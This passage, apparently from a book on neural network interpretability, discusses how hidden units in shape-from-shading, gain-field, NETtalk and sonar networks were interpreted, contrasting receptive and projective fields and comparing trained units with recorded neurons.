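The output units are an even clearer example, because the researchers had specified in advance what each should represent. When tested with bars, each unit responded best at a particular angle, responded equally wherever the bar fell in its receptive field, and responded less to long bars. Neurons in the visual cortex called complex cells behave the same way. A researcher who knew only these results could have accurately described each output unit's responses to bars without suspecting that it represents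 curvature.

### What the outgoing weights distinguish

Since every output unit has a known meaning, a hidden unit's outgoing weights show which answers it supports. Sejnowski and Lehky found three patterns:

| Outgoing weights differ mainly between | Information the unit provides |
|---|---|
| Columns | the direction of the greatest curvature |
| Rows for convex and concave surfaces | whether the surface is a bump or a hollow |
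| Rows for the larger and smaller curvature | apparently the ratio of the two curvatures |

Units with strong preferences among the columns had little preference between convex and concave, and vice versa. The few units in the last row of the table had circular receptive fields, so they also look different on the input side. Some of the direction units, and apparently some of the sign units, had bar-type or edge-type receptive fields.

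The same patterns appeared in many training runs from different random weights, which is better evidence than a single network could give, although the details of the receptive fields varied. Some hidden units developed no pattern, and the network needed only about 20 of its 27 to reach its best performance. Removing the others had no effect. The researchers also warned that some receptive fields were irregular, and that several units together might carry information that is not apparent in any one of them.

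### One unit with two names

The unit in the bottom right corner of the published weight diagram strongly inhibits the output units for convex curvature and has little preference among directions. Sejnowski and Lehky do not describe its incoming weights separately, but they present the circular receptive fields as exceptions, so this unit's receptive field probably has the usual elongated regions.

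Judging by its inputs, we would then call the hidden unit a "bar detector" for a particular angle, but judging by its outputs, we would call it a "not convex" unit. Half of the 24 output units represent convex curvature, two for each of the six directions, and the hidden unit lowers the activity of all 12 by similar amounts. The angle of the bar, the most striking feature of the receptive field, makes hardly any difference to the unit's effect on the output.

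"Not convex" describes the unit's role better, but it does not predict the unit's activity. A hollow shaded at a different angle could leave the unit off, and a bright bar on a flat surface could turn it on. The bar would then wrongly count as evidence against a bump. Predicting that mistake requires both names, as it did for the zoo unit. A fuller description would be "evidence against a bump, from shading that runs at this angle". Other units must supply the same evidence from shading at other angles.

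The unit in the bottom left corner is a simpler case, with a strong preference for one direction and little for either sign of curvature, so the angle does matter to its role. Even here, the name "bar detector" is misleading, because the angle describes the curvature of a surface rather than the boundary of an object.

The evidence for these names comes from the weights. The chapter gives no measurements of how often each unit was active for bumps and hollows, or of how the answers changed when the researchers removed a unit with a clear pattern.

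### Why a receptive field does not fix a function

The general argument is easiest to see with two hidden units that have identical incoming weights and biases. Suppose they feed four output units, two for surfaces that curve from side to side and two for surfaces that curve up and down:

| Hidden unit | Side to side, convex | Side to side, concave | Up and down, convex | Up and down, concave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
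| P | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| Q | −3 | +3 | −3 | +3 |

P and Q have the same activity for every possible image, so they could not be told apart by recording their activity. Yet P provides evidence about direction and Q about sign. A unit's receptive field determines when it is active, but the effect of that activity depends on its projective field, a term Lehky and Sejnowski introduced.

In a trained network, the two sets of weights depend on each other. Backpropagation is unlikely to build up Q's weights unless the unit's activity helps to separate bumps from hollows. A unit equally active for both could not provide evidence about sign by itself. The receptive field therefore narrows down the unit's possible roles but does not determine which one it plays.

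The 1988 article claims only that the network illustrates how difficult it is to deduce function from receptive fields alone. The 1987 chapter goes further and says that a hidden unit's function was "only revealed when its outputs were examined". This is right about the choice between direction and sign. But the training images had no boundaries, which is enough to reject "boundary detector" as an account of what the unit learned to do, without examining its outgoing weights.

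A mathematical result in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) extends the argument from one unit to a whole layer. In networks where every unit outputs its net input, the incoming weights only have to preserve enough information for the outgoing weights to produce the right answers. The paper illustrates this with a network that solves its task while the hidden patterns for its items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

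Keeping the weights as small as possible removes much of this freedom, because the training data then determine how similar the hidden patterns for any two items are. But they still don't determine what each unit detects. If two hidden units have activities h₁ and h₂, another network can use (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 instead, with outgoing weights mixed in the same way. The outputs, the similarities and the sum of the squared weights stay the same, but both receptive fields change. Logistic units don't allow this exact substitution, so the result only suggests what might happen in the shading network.

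### Pentland's rival mechanism

Alex Pentland derived a different way to recover shape from shading instead of training a network to find one. Pentland (1988), in *Shape Information from Shading*, argued that people interpret shading as if brightness varied linearly with a surface's slope, and proposed a simple biological mechanism based on this idea. He returned to it in *A Possible Neural Mechanism for Computing Shape from Shading* (1989). The derivation is in *Linear Shape From Shading* (1990), which starts from the equation:

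I = k₁ + k₂p + k₃q

Here I is the brightness at a point, p and q are the surface's slopes along the two axes of the image, and the constants depend on the surface and the light. If the surface is a ripple of height A sin(ωx), its slope is Aω cos(ωx) and the brightness is k₁ + k₂Aω cos(ωx). The image is also a ripple with the same spacing, but it is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the surface, and its strength is proportional to ω. A ripple with half the spacing and the same height is twice as steep, so its shading is twice as strong.

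Reversing these changes recovers the surface, because any surface is a sum of ripples with different spacings and directions. Pentland's mechanism passes the image through filters, each tuned to ripples of one direction, spacing and phase. It exchanges the outputs of filters that differ in phase by a quarter of a cycle and divides each output by the ripple's frequency. It then equalises the average response across directions, to remove the bias from the lighting, and rebuilds the surface with a second set of identical filters.

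On an artificial mountain landscape, the standard deviation of the errors was about 5% of the surface's standard deviation. The method cannot detect ripples that run parallel to the light's direction across the image, since they produce no shading in this approximation. It also reconstructs changes in a surface's colour as changes in its shape. For example, on a photograph of a carved ram's head, dirt in two corners came out as bulges.

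Pentland's filters have elongated receptive fields much like those of Lehky and Sejnowski's hidden units, but each filter measures a single ripple in the height of the surface, and none represents convexity or the direction of greatest curvature. This strengthens the argument that a receptive field doesn't determine a unit's function. It also makes the labels given to the shading network's hidden units a less reliable guide to what units do in other systems with similar receptive fields, such as the visual cortex.

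The network and Pentland's model seem to rely on different parts of the shading. A parabolic surface has a height of −(ax² + by²)/2, so its slopes are −ax and −by. In Pentland's equation, its brightness is k₁ − k₂ax − k₃by, a uniform ramp from light to dark. The ON and OFF inputs do not respond to a uniform ramp, because the lighter half of the surroundings cancels the darker half. The network must therefore use the departures from linear shading that Pentland's approximation leaves out.

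Later work supports the assumption that a small patch of shading contains usable information about curvature. *Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* describes a 2023 model that estimates one measure of curvature separately in each receptive field. The estimates stay quite stable when the lighting changes. The model's design comes largely from mathematical analysis of what can be inferred from shading under any light, so it does not show what a hidden unit would learn from examples.

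### Does a projective field fix a function?

Sejnowski and Lehky could read the outgoing weights only because they had chosen what each output unit would represent. In a network with a second hidden layer, the outgoing weights of the first would lead to units that nobody had assigned a meaning. The researchers recognised that a unit's role can be inferred only indirectly, from the next stage of processing. In the brain, even finding the connections is difficult. Sejnowski wrote a chapter called "What Are the Projective Fields of Cortical Neurons?" for *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience*, a collection of open questions edited by van Hemmen and Sejnowski (2006).

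Turner, Salganicoff and colleagues (1989) objected in *Receptive Fields for the Determination of Textured Surface Inclination* that training a network often "only pushes the problem back one level". Even when every output has a name, which makes receptive and projective fields easy to inspect, someone still has to work out what computation the fields perform together. The names of the shading units show which units provide evidence about direction or sign, but they give no formula for getting that evidence from brightness.

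Turner and colleagues' solution was to derive the computation before training the network. The network's task was to estimate the slant of a textured surface. Texture looks finer as a surface recedes, and the rate at which it becomes finer across the image depends on the slant. They used this geometry to predict that a useful receptive field would be an elongated positive band with negative regions on either side. The band lies on a plot of texture fineness against image position, and its angle corresponds to the slant.

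They then trained a network with 144 inputs, which measured 12 levels of fineness in two orientations at six points of the image. Its hidden layer developed receptive fields much like the predicted ones. "Texture-gradient detector" is a well-supported name for these units because it came from an analysis of the task, not from the trained weights. Plotting the weights by position alone would have hidden the pattern.

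### Describing units by their effects in 2025 and 2026

In large language models, the final outputs do have names, since each is a token (a word or part of a word). *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* uses this in two output-based methods for describing features. One amplifies a feature and records which tokens become more likely. The other applies the model's final layer of weights directly to the feature and lists the tokens with the highest scores, which is the closest equivalent to reading a hidden unit's outgoing weights in the shading network. Descriptions based on inputs often failed to capture the effects of amplifying a feature. The output-based descriptions also helped find inputs that activate features previously thought to be "dead".

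The direct method skips any layers between the feature and the output, so it can miss effects that depend on them. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses a more local approach to study a language model comparing two numbers. It maps a neuron's receptive field by recording the neuron's activity over a grid of prompts. It then restores only that neuron to its normal value and measures how far neurons in the next layer shift. This gives both the receptive and projective fields of the same neuron, but the neurons in the next layer still need to be interpreted separately.

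*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) credits Lehky and Sejnowski with distinguishing the two fields, and combines both fields into one number, the unit's contribution. In the simplest version, this is the unit's activity multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activity. For example, a strongly active unit (0.9) with a rate of −2 contributes −1.8, which lowers the output.

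Melander and colleagues measured contributions in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. For any one image, fewer groups of units made large contributions than were highly active. To stop the network recognising a particular class, they had to remove fewer groups when they chose them by contribution than when they chose them by activity. This is direct evidence that activity alone is a poor guide to which units an answer depends on.

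A single number for the effect on the output can still hide contributions that cancel along different paths. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that resembles XOR. The output is a + b − ab, with a middle unit computing ab. If both inputs are 2, the output is 0. By the paper's measure, a contributes +2 through its direct path and −2 through the middle unit. These sum to 0, so a appears to have no effect.

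Liu and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a trained network that recognises handwritten digits. One unit in its first hidden layer was often active for images of a 3 but contributed little to the output for "3". When they separated the 16,384 paths from this unit through the next two layers, they found strong positive and negative effects that nearly cancelled. These effects were about as large as those behind the unit's clear support for "9" and its clear opposition to "8", so measuring only the total effect on "3" would miss most of what the unit's outgoing connections do.

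## Comparing hidden units with recorded neurons in the gain-field model

Some hidden units in the shape-from-shading network resembled neurons that other researchers had described decades earlier. David Zipser and Richard Andersen could make a closer comparison because Andersen's laboratory had recorded from neurons in the part of the monkey brain they wanted to model. In 1988 they reported that a backpropagation network trained to locate objects relative to the head had developed hidden units much like the recorded neurons. Researchers could then use neural recordings as a new kind of evidence about hidden units, and hidden units as evidence about neurons.

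### What the neurons respond to

When the eyes move, the image of a stationary object slides across the retina. To reach for the object, the brain has to combine the image's position with the direction of the eyes. For small horizontal angles, the relation is a sum:

h = r + e

Here r is the object's position relative to the point of gaze, e is the direction of gaze relative to straight ahead, and h is the object's position relative to the head. If the eyes point 20° to the left and the object is 30° to the right of the point of gaze, the object is 10° to the right of the head's midline.

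People with damage to the posterior parietal cortex often can't reach accurately for objects that they see perfectly well. *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes recordings from area 7a, part of this region, in monkeys whose heads were held still. The experimenters first found the retinal position at which a flashed stimulus excited a neuron most. They then flashed the stimulus at that position while the monkey looked in each of nine directions. A neuron sensitive only to retinal position would have responded equally each time.

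Most of the neurons did not. One was active when the monkey looked up and to the left, less active when it looked straight ahead, and silent when it looked down and to the right. Its receptive field stayed at the same place on the retina, and only the strength of the response changed. Andersen and Zipser called the pattern over the nine directions a spatial gain field, and modelled the firing rate as a product:

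A = W(r₁, r₂) × G(e₁, e₂)

W is the neuron's tuning to horizontal and vertical position on the retina, and it is often roughly bell-shaped. G is the gain, which depends on the horizontal and vertical direction of the eyes, e₁ and e₂. In many neurons, G is close to a tilted plane, a + be₁ + ce₂.

Suppose a neuron has horizontal tuning only. Let W peak at 20 spikes per second for a stimulus 10° to the right of the point of gaze and fall off on either side as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10°. Let G be 1 − e/40, where positive angles are to the right.

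| Gaze (e) | Position on retina (r) | Position relative to head (h) | Gain | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | 10° | −10° | 1.5 | 30 |
| 0° | 10° | 10° | 1.0 | 20 |
| 20° | 10° | 30° | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0° | 22° | 22° | 1.0 | 10 |
| −20° | 30° | 10° | 1.5 | 4 |

This neuron's firing rate alone is not enough to locate an object relative to the head. The second and last rows have the same object position but very different firing rates, while the third and fourth have the same firing rate but different positions.

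Two such neurons together can give the direction of gaze. If the second has the same retinal tuning but a gain of 1 + e/40, the pair fires at 10 and 30 spikes per second in the third row. The difference divided by the sum is 0.5, and multiplying by 40 gives the direction of gaze, 20°. Half the sum gives the retinal tuning without the gain, and more neurons with other receptive fields can determine the retinal position. Andersen and Zipser never found a neuron in area 7a that signalled a location relative to the head regardless of eye position, so they concluded that the code must be distributed over many neurons.

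Moving the eyes also moves the image of the room on the retina, which might have caused the effect. To rule this out, the experimenters made many of the recordings in darkness. In another control, prisms made the monkey turn its eyes without shifting the background image, and 11 of 12 neurons behaved as before.

### A network for the same task

The network had 100 retinal input units in a 10 × 10 grid, spaced 8° apart, each with a bell-shaped receptive field. Four more input units encoded eye position, two for horizontal and two for vertical. In each pair, one unit's activity rose as the other's fell. Zipser and Andersen modeled both kinds of input on neurons in area 7a, where some respond only to visual stimuli and others only to eye position, mostly linearly.

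All the inputs fed a hidden layer, which had nine units in the simulations shown and fed the outputs. The researchers tried two output formats. In the monotonic format, the activity of two or four output units rose or fell steadily with the object's position relative to the head. In the Gaussian format, each output unit had a bell-shaped response centred on one position relative to the head. They chose the monotonic format partly because an animal could supply the right answer itself by looking directly at the object, since its eye position then matches the object's position relative to the head.

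Each training trial paired a random retinal position with a random eye position. After about 1,000 trials, the error had fallen below 8°, the spacing of the retinal inputs, and it kept shrinking towards zero.

With monotonic outputs, this task hardly needs a hidden layer, because the answer is a sum that direct weights from the inputs to the outputs can approximate well. The hidden units are therefore one of many ways to do the task, as in the encoder networks. Since the task didn't require them, their resemblance to neurons needs another explanation.

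### Which properties matched

Neurons in area 7a often fire before any stimulus appears, and this background activity can also depend on eye position. Andersen and Zipser therefore measured two gain fields for each neuron, one for its total activity during the stimulus and one for the visually evoked part, which is the total minus the background.

The researchers recorded complete gain fields for 87 neurons and set aside 16 whose evoked activity did not depend on eye position. A plane fitted the evoked responses well for 39% of the rest. Another 38% had a planar component but also a bump or other departure from the plane, and 23% had no planar component. About half of the middle group "looked very planar", and by including these the researchers put the share of planar or largely planar gain fields at 55%, a figure that therefore depends partly on judgment.

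Zipser (1989), in *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation*, gives the corresponding figures for the hidden units:

| | Total activity planar | Evoked activity planar or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in area 7a | 80% | 55% |
| Hidden units, monotonic outputs | 100% | 78% |
| Hidden units, Gaussian outputs | 100% | 36% |

For evoked activity, the proportions recorded in neurons fall between those in the two versions of the network, so neither version reproduced them. This could mean that the cortex uses both output formats, as Andersen and Zipser suggested. The modellers' choice of output format more than doubled the share of planar units.

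Andersen and Zipser sorted receptive fields into three classes, those with a single peak, one main peak and some smaller ones, or several main peaks. The network's hidden units had large, smooth and sometimes oddly shaped receptive fields, and the published examples look very much like those of neurons. They described this comparison as qualitative and gave no measure of how similar a hidden unit and a neuron had to be to count as a match.

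They also divided the neurons with planar total activity into three types by how the background and evoked responses varied relative to each other. In 28% the two rose and fell together, in 48% only the evoked response changed, and in 24% they changed in different directions. Different versions of the model produced each type: networks with trained biases mostly produced the first, networks with fixed biases often produced the second, and networks with Gaussian outputs produced the third. Andersen and Zipser inferred that about half the neurons receive inhibition that learning does not adjust. This is possible, but the agreement is less impressive than if a single network had produced the right mixture, because a model with three settings has a good chance of matching three types of neuron.

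The network never produced the peaked gain fields found in 22% of the neurons, and Andersen and Zipser suggested that these cells may have another function. Zipser later estimated that the hidden units accounted in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area.

### Addition that looks like multiplication

Nothing in the network multiplies a visual signal by an eye-position signal. A hidden unit adds them and passes the sum through the logistic function. Let v be what the stimulus adds to the net input and p the part due to eye position and the bias. The background activity is then σ(p), where σ is the logistic function, and the evoked response is σ(v + p) − σ(p). With v = 2, it behaves like this:

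| Eye position and bias (p) | Background | Total with stimulus | Evoked response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Between the first two rows, the change in eye position raises the evoked response almost fourfold, although the stimulus is the same. An experimenter would report a strong gain effect, with the background rising in parallel. Between the last two rows, the background still rises but the evoked response falls, because the unit is close to saturation. In the middle of the curve, eye position changes the background and leaves the evoked response about the same. Andersen and Zipser had seen all of these patterns in neurons. They explained them by position on the logistic curve, which is probably the model's most useful result because it accounts for several puzzling responses with one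 mechanism that a neuron could plausibly have.

The same equation shows how much of the resemblance existed before training. For a fixed stimulus, a hidden unit's net input is a constant plus a weighted sum of the eye inputs. If those inputs are linear in eye position, the sum is a plane whatever the weights are. The logistic function can bend the plane but can't put a peak in it. Every hidden unit, even one with random weights, must therefore have a total gain field that slopes in one direction. This is why the model had no peaked gain fields in total activity. The 100% figure in the table also follows from the inputs and the activation function, so it isn't evidence that learning found a code like the brain's.

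According to Zipser, training smoothed the receptive fields, strengthened a single peak and usually shifted it away from the centre of the retina. But the most complex fields recorded in area 7a look like those of untrained units, and trained units rarely had them. In Zipser's comparison, three of the hidden units shown beside the most complex neurons were untrained. A unit with random weights can evidently match a neuron's receptive field, so a match doesn't show that the unit has learned to do what the neuron does.

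### Training with a reward signal

Andersen and Zipser thought the similarity suggested that area 7a uses "the same computational algorithm discovered by back-propagation". Zipser added that this implied only that the brain might use some procedure analogous to backpropagation, not that it learns by backpropagation itself. The usual objection to backpropagation in the brain was that the algorithm sends a separate, detailed error signal back through every connection, and nobody knew how neurons could do that.

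Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1991), in *A more biologically plausible learning rule than backpropagation*, trained similar networks by another method, called associative reward-penalty. An earlier conference paper, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1990), in *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, explains how it works. Each hidden and output unit is either on or off at random, with the probability p of being on given by the logistic function. After each trial, every unit receives the same number R, between 0 for a very bad answer and 1 for a perfect one. The main part of the rule changes the weight from unit j to unit i by

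Δw = ρR(xᵢ − pᵢ)xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two units' states and ρ is a learning rate of about 0.3. A second, much smaller term penalises what the unit did on a bad trial.

If unit i had a 0.6 probability of turning on and did turn on, a reward of 0.9 raises the weight from an active input by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.108. If it had stayed off and the reward were the same, the weight would have fallen by 0.162. Over many trials, the average change is proportional to the difference between the average reward when the unit is on and when it is off. Because each unit turns on and off at random, its weights can be adjusted according to whether its own activity increases the reward, without any information about the other units' errors.

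The learning curve was much noisier than with backpropagation, but training took a comparable number of trials. The hidden units again had largely planar gain fields and large, complex receptive fields. The individual weights differed from those found with backpropagation, but Mazzoni and colleagues could transfer a whole set of weights from one kind of network to the other with no appreciable loss of accuracy. The 1991 article also reports that adding a layer between the hidden and output units did not change the findings.

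Mazzoni and colleagues concluded that the units' properties are not specific to backpropagation, and their experiment supports this well. They thought this made the network more plausible as a model of area 7a. But if two very different learning rules produce the same hidden units, finding such units in a brain can't show which rule the brain uses. Both kinds of network had the same sort of inputs and the same logistic curve, which are enough by themselves to produce sloping gain fields.

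### One response, several possible uses

Zipser and Andersen treated a gain field as a step towards head-centred location. Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, argued that the same neurons could serve many purposes at once. Basis functions are a set of simple functions that can approximate almost any other function when added together with suitable weights, as sines and cosines do. Pouget and Sejnowski proposed that each parietal neuron computes one such function, a bell curve for retinal position multiplied by a sigmoid for eye position:

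B(r, e) = exp(−(r − rᵢ)² / 2s²) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(e − eᵢ)/T))

The values rᵢ and eᵢ differ from neuron to neuron, while s sets the width of the bell and T sets the steepness of the sigmoid.

The multiplication matters because adding a retinal part and an eye part can't make an output unit respond only to objects straight ahead of the head. Such a unit must be on for r = 0 with e = 0 and for r = 20 with e = −20, but off for r = 20 with e = 0 and for r = 0 with e = −20. A sum can't meet all four conditions, for the same reason that a single unit can't compute XOR.

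Pouget and Sejnowski built 121 of these units, with 11 retinal positions and 11 eye positions, and trained only the weights from them to two outputs. One output had to respond to a position relative to the head and the other to a position on the retina. The average error was within 3% for both. The same 121 units thus served two frames of reference, and adding more outputs could provide others. On this account, a gain-field unit does not represent location relative to the head, or any other single location. Its role depends on which units receive its output, as with the two hypothetical units in the shading network that shared a receptive field.

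The proposal requires neurons to respond nonlinearly to eye position. The planar gain fields don't rule this out, because a sigmoid centred on straight ahead and sampled at −20°, 0° and 20° gives three points on a straight line, for example 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. Nine directions of gaze were too few to distinguish a sigmoid from a plane. Pouget and Sejnowski extended the fitted planes of 174 neurons to find the eye position at which each neuron would stop firing. Many reached zero within 40° of straight ahead, the normal range of eye movements. Since a firing rate can't go below zero, those gain fields can't be planes over the whole range. The estimate assumes that the neurons keep responding linearly beyond the tested positions. The result is good evidence against a purely linear code but doesn't establish that the curves are sigmoids.

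They also used Andersen and Zipser's three types to classify at least 71% of the tested neurons as combining the two signals nonlinearly. A logistic unit that only adds its inputs would also be classified this way, so the result cannot show whether the neurons work like Zipser and Andersen's hidden units or truly multiply the signals.

### How quickly gain fields follow the eyes

All these comparisons used steady gaze. But the eyes jump several times a second, and a gain field helps locate things only if it updates quickly enough after each jump. Suppose the eyes jump from straight ahead to 20° right and a light appears at the new point of gaze. If the eye-position inputs have not changed yet, Zipser and Andersen's network will place the light straight ahead, an error of 20°.

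Xu and colleagues found something like this delay in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a neighbour of area 7a that also has gain fields. According to the summary of their work in *Neural Network Evidence for the Coupling of Presaccadic Visual Remapping* (2016), gain fields in LIP did not represent the new eye position until about 150 milliseconds after the eyes jumped.

Graf and Andersen (2014) disagreed in *Inferring eye position from populations of lateral intraparietal neurons*. They recorded 343 LIP neurons in two monkeys and inferred eye position statistically from many neurons at once. The inference was accurate before, during and after the jump, and 20 well-chosen neurons did nearly as well as the full set. A single neuron could give almost no information about some planned eye movements that were predicted perfectly from the population. But being able to read eye position from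 20 selected neurons doesn't show that the brain reads it the same way. Part of the accuracy also came from combining the old eye position with the direction of the planned movement, which is different from a gain field that updates quickly.

Eye position effects may update faster in other areas. *Eye position effects on the remapped memory trace of visual motion* (2016) reports that in the medial superior temporal area, which responds to visual motion, the effect of eye position changed almost as soon as the eyes reached their new position.

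Stocks and Hamker (2025), in *Bridging Conflicting Views on Eye Position Signals*, used a model with two groups of gain-field units to try to reconcile the findings from LIP. One group receives a brief copy of the command to move the eyes, which starts before the movement. The other receives a signal from the eye muscles that arrives 120 to 250 milliseconds late. A weighted sum over both groups could predict and follow the eye's position, even though many individual units lagged behind, as Xu and colleagues had found. The simulated eyes always jumped 20° to the right, so following them was easier than following arbitrary movements. The model shows that the two sets of recordings are compatible, but not that LIP contains these two groups.

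### The same argument about grid cells

The dispute over what resemblance can prove has since moved to grid cells, which are neurons in a region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires whenever an animal is at any of a set of places that form a regular triangular lattice. Several groups trained networks to track their position from their own movements and found hidden units with similar lattices. The groups suggested that the brain has grid cells because these cells solve this task well.

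Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained networks with many settings and found that the networks usually learned to track position without developing lattices. Lattices depended on particular choices, above all on how the designers encoded position in the training targets. Sorscher and colleagues replied that their earlier theory predicts which encodings produce lattices, so the result is not fragile. In 2023 Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others obtained grid-like units using training objectives based instead on what a good code for space should do.

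Both sides accept that the training target matters a lot, and Zipser's figures of 78% and 36% also support this. The grid-cell critics went further and tested how often networks solve the task without the brain-like units. Andersen and Zipser showed what receptive fields look like before training, but they didn't do the same for gain fields, which would have shown that almost any weights produce them.

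### What to call a gain-field unit

The neuron in the first table responds most to an object slightly to the right of the point of gaze while the eyes are turned left. This verbal description predicts when the neuron will be most active, but it is much less useful for predicting intermediate activity, because a stimulus position that drives the neuron weakly, combined with a high gain, can produce the same response as a position that drives it strongly, combined with a low gain. The formula W × G predicts the response in every case, but it has several fitted numbers and describes the response without naming a property of the scene.

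Zipser and Andersen trained the network to output location relative to the head, which is represented by the hidden layer as a whole rather than by any single unit. If one unit detected head-centred location, it would be equally active in the second and last rows of the table, but its rates there are 20 and 4. Hidden units and neurons both respond to a stimulus at a particular place on the retina, and eye position scales the response. This description leaves open what either is for.

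## Hidden units in sonar, text-to-speech and driving networks

The gain-field network and the smaller networks before it learned from inputs their designers had made up, such as strings of bits, two invented families and simulated positions on a retina. In the late 1980s researchers also tried to interpret hidden units in networks trained on sonar echoes, English spelling and video of roads. Unlike the XOR networks, these had too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all, with about 17 billion for the text-to-speech network.

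### Sonar echoes

Gorman and Sejnowski (1988), in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, used 208 sonar returns to train and test networks to tell a metal cylinder from rock. For comparison, three trained people each classified 100 of the returns, chosen at random, and got between 88% and 97% right. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new return the label of the most similar stored one, got 82.7% right.

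The human scores measure how often people gave the right answer, so they can't show whether people used the same properties of the echo as the hidden units. The people may also have used information in the raw signal that was missing from the processed data.

The nearest-neighbour method has no hidden units and learns no features, so a network with similar accuracy does not necessarily detect any property of the echo that a person could name. Naming a hidden unit after such a property requires evidence from the unit itself.

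The network did somewhat better on new echoes when the training and test sets had a balanced mix of aspect angles, the angles from which the sonar viewed the target. A feature that separates cylinder from rock at one angle may be less useful at another. A label for a hidden unit needs testing at several angles, because one that fits echoes from the end of a cylinder could fail for echoes from its side.

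### Single units in NETtalk

NETtalk converts written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. It moves a window seven letters wide along the text and outputs the phoneme for the middle letter (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987, *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*). The other six letters provide context, which the network needs because the same letter can have different sounds, like the "a" in "gave" and "have".

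Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries. The 203 inputs feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 outputs. Twenty-one of the outputs represent features of the sound, such as whether it is voiced and where in the mouth it is made, and the other five represent stress and syllable boundaries. The network has 18,629 weights, including a threshold for every unit.

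A network without hidden units got 82% of the phonemes right in the 1,000 most common English words, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. Simple links from letters to sounds are therefore enough for much of the task. NETtalk's hidden layer has to carry these links too, so it is harder to tell which units have learned something about context.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined a network with 80 hidden units that had reached 95% accuracy. For each letter of each word, they drew every hidden unit as a square whose area showed how active the unit was. On average, about 20% of the units, or about 16, were highly active for any given letter, and most of the rest were nearly off. This code falls between a local one and one in which every unit helps represent every letter.

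These figures also suggest that a typical unit did not detect just one letter-to-sound correspondence, such as "c" pronounced as "k". If a fifth of the units are highly active for each letter, the average unit is highly active for a fifth of the letters. The training words contained 79 different correspondences, so a unit that detected only one would usually be highly active much less often.

Many units were highly active only for certain letters, sounds or correspondences, but few could be described unambiguously. Sejnowski and Rosenberg give a single example, a unit that responded only to vowels. Most units took part in more than one regularity.

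Saying that a unit "responds only to vowels" is a weaker claim than saying it "detects vowels", because the unit could stay off for many vowels. In the symmetry network, for example, unit A came on only for asymmetric strings but stayed off for half of them. Sejnowski and Rosenberg don't report what share of the vowels turned their unit on, so although its activity was good evidence of a vowel, we can't tell whether a consonant was likely when it was off.

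The researchers' choice of output code also made a vowel unit likely. Every vowel turns on at least one of three output units for vowel height, and almost no consonant uses them. A hidden unit that comes on for vowels can therefore help with all three. As with the sloping gain fields, part of what the network appears to have learned was already built into the task by its designers.

### Patterns that recur when units don't

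To find out how the hidden layer was organised, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged each unit's activity over every occurrence of each letter-to-sound correspondence. This gave 79 lists of 80 averages, one list for each correspondence. A clustering program joined the most similar lists into groups, then joined the most similar groups, until it had a single tree.

The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. It then divided the vowels mainly by letter, and grouped the consonants more by similarity of sound. The grouping of vowels by letter is probably more informative, because the output code describes sounds, not spelling.

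Three networks trained from different random starts had completely different weights but produced the same tree, apart from some details. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find units with the same function in different networks. They concluded that researchers should look for constant properties in groups of units rather than "at the level of the synapse or the neuron".

This is good evidence that the organisation recurs, although three networks is a small sample and the output code encouraged the main division. But clustering can't show how a feature is divided among the units, because it uses only the distances between whole patterns. Mixing the activities of two units, as in the earlier example of h₁ and h₂, leaves every distance unchanged. So the same tree could come from a network with a single vowel unit or one that spreads the distinction over 20 units.

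### Damage to the weights

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also damaged a trained network by adding a random number to every weight. Numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect on its accuracy, although the weights averaged only about 0.8 in magnitude. Accuracy fell gradually as the changes got larger.

This is less surprising than the size of the network's receptive fields suggests, because only seven of a hidden unit's 203 inputs are on at a time, one for each position in the window. Together with the unit's threshold, that makes eight random changes to its net input, which partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.8. Most units were nearly off, and if such a unit's net input rises from −4 to −3.2, its activity rises only from 0.02 to 0.04. A unit in the middle of the logistic curve would go from 0.50 to 0.69. The program then chose the phoneme whose code was closest to the output pattern,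 so small errors in the outputs often made no difference.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in a chapter of *Perspectives in Memory Research*, damaged 22 copies of the network more heavily by adding random numbers between −1.2 and 1.2 to the weights. The resulting accuracies had a standard deviation of 6%, so the effect depended to some extent on which weights changed and in which direction. When they retrained a damaged network, it recovered quickly during the first pass through the words and more slowly after that. From the same level of accuracy, it improved much faster than it had during the original training.

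They took the results as a sign that no single unit or connection was essential. Randomly changing all the weights gives weak evidence for this, because it leaves every unit in place with roughly its old receptive field. Removing the units one at a time, as Mozer and Smolensky did, would test this directly.

The damage experiment is more useful as a guide to reading weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that each weight needs a precision of only about 0.25, so a smaller difference between two weights is probably not meaningful. A consistent pattern of small weights could still matter, because its effects would add up instead of cancelling.

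### Hidden units that look like roads

Shultz and Elman found that weight diagrams only occasionally "yield interesting insights" and are more often most notable for their complexity and how much they vary between networks that learned the same problem. Pomerleau argued in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992) that such diagrams are more useful for driving than for other tasks because the position of things in the image matters so much.

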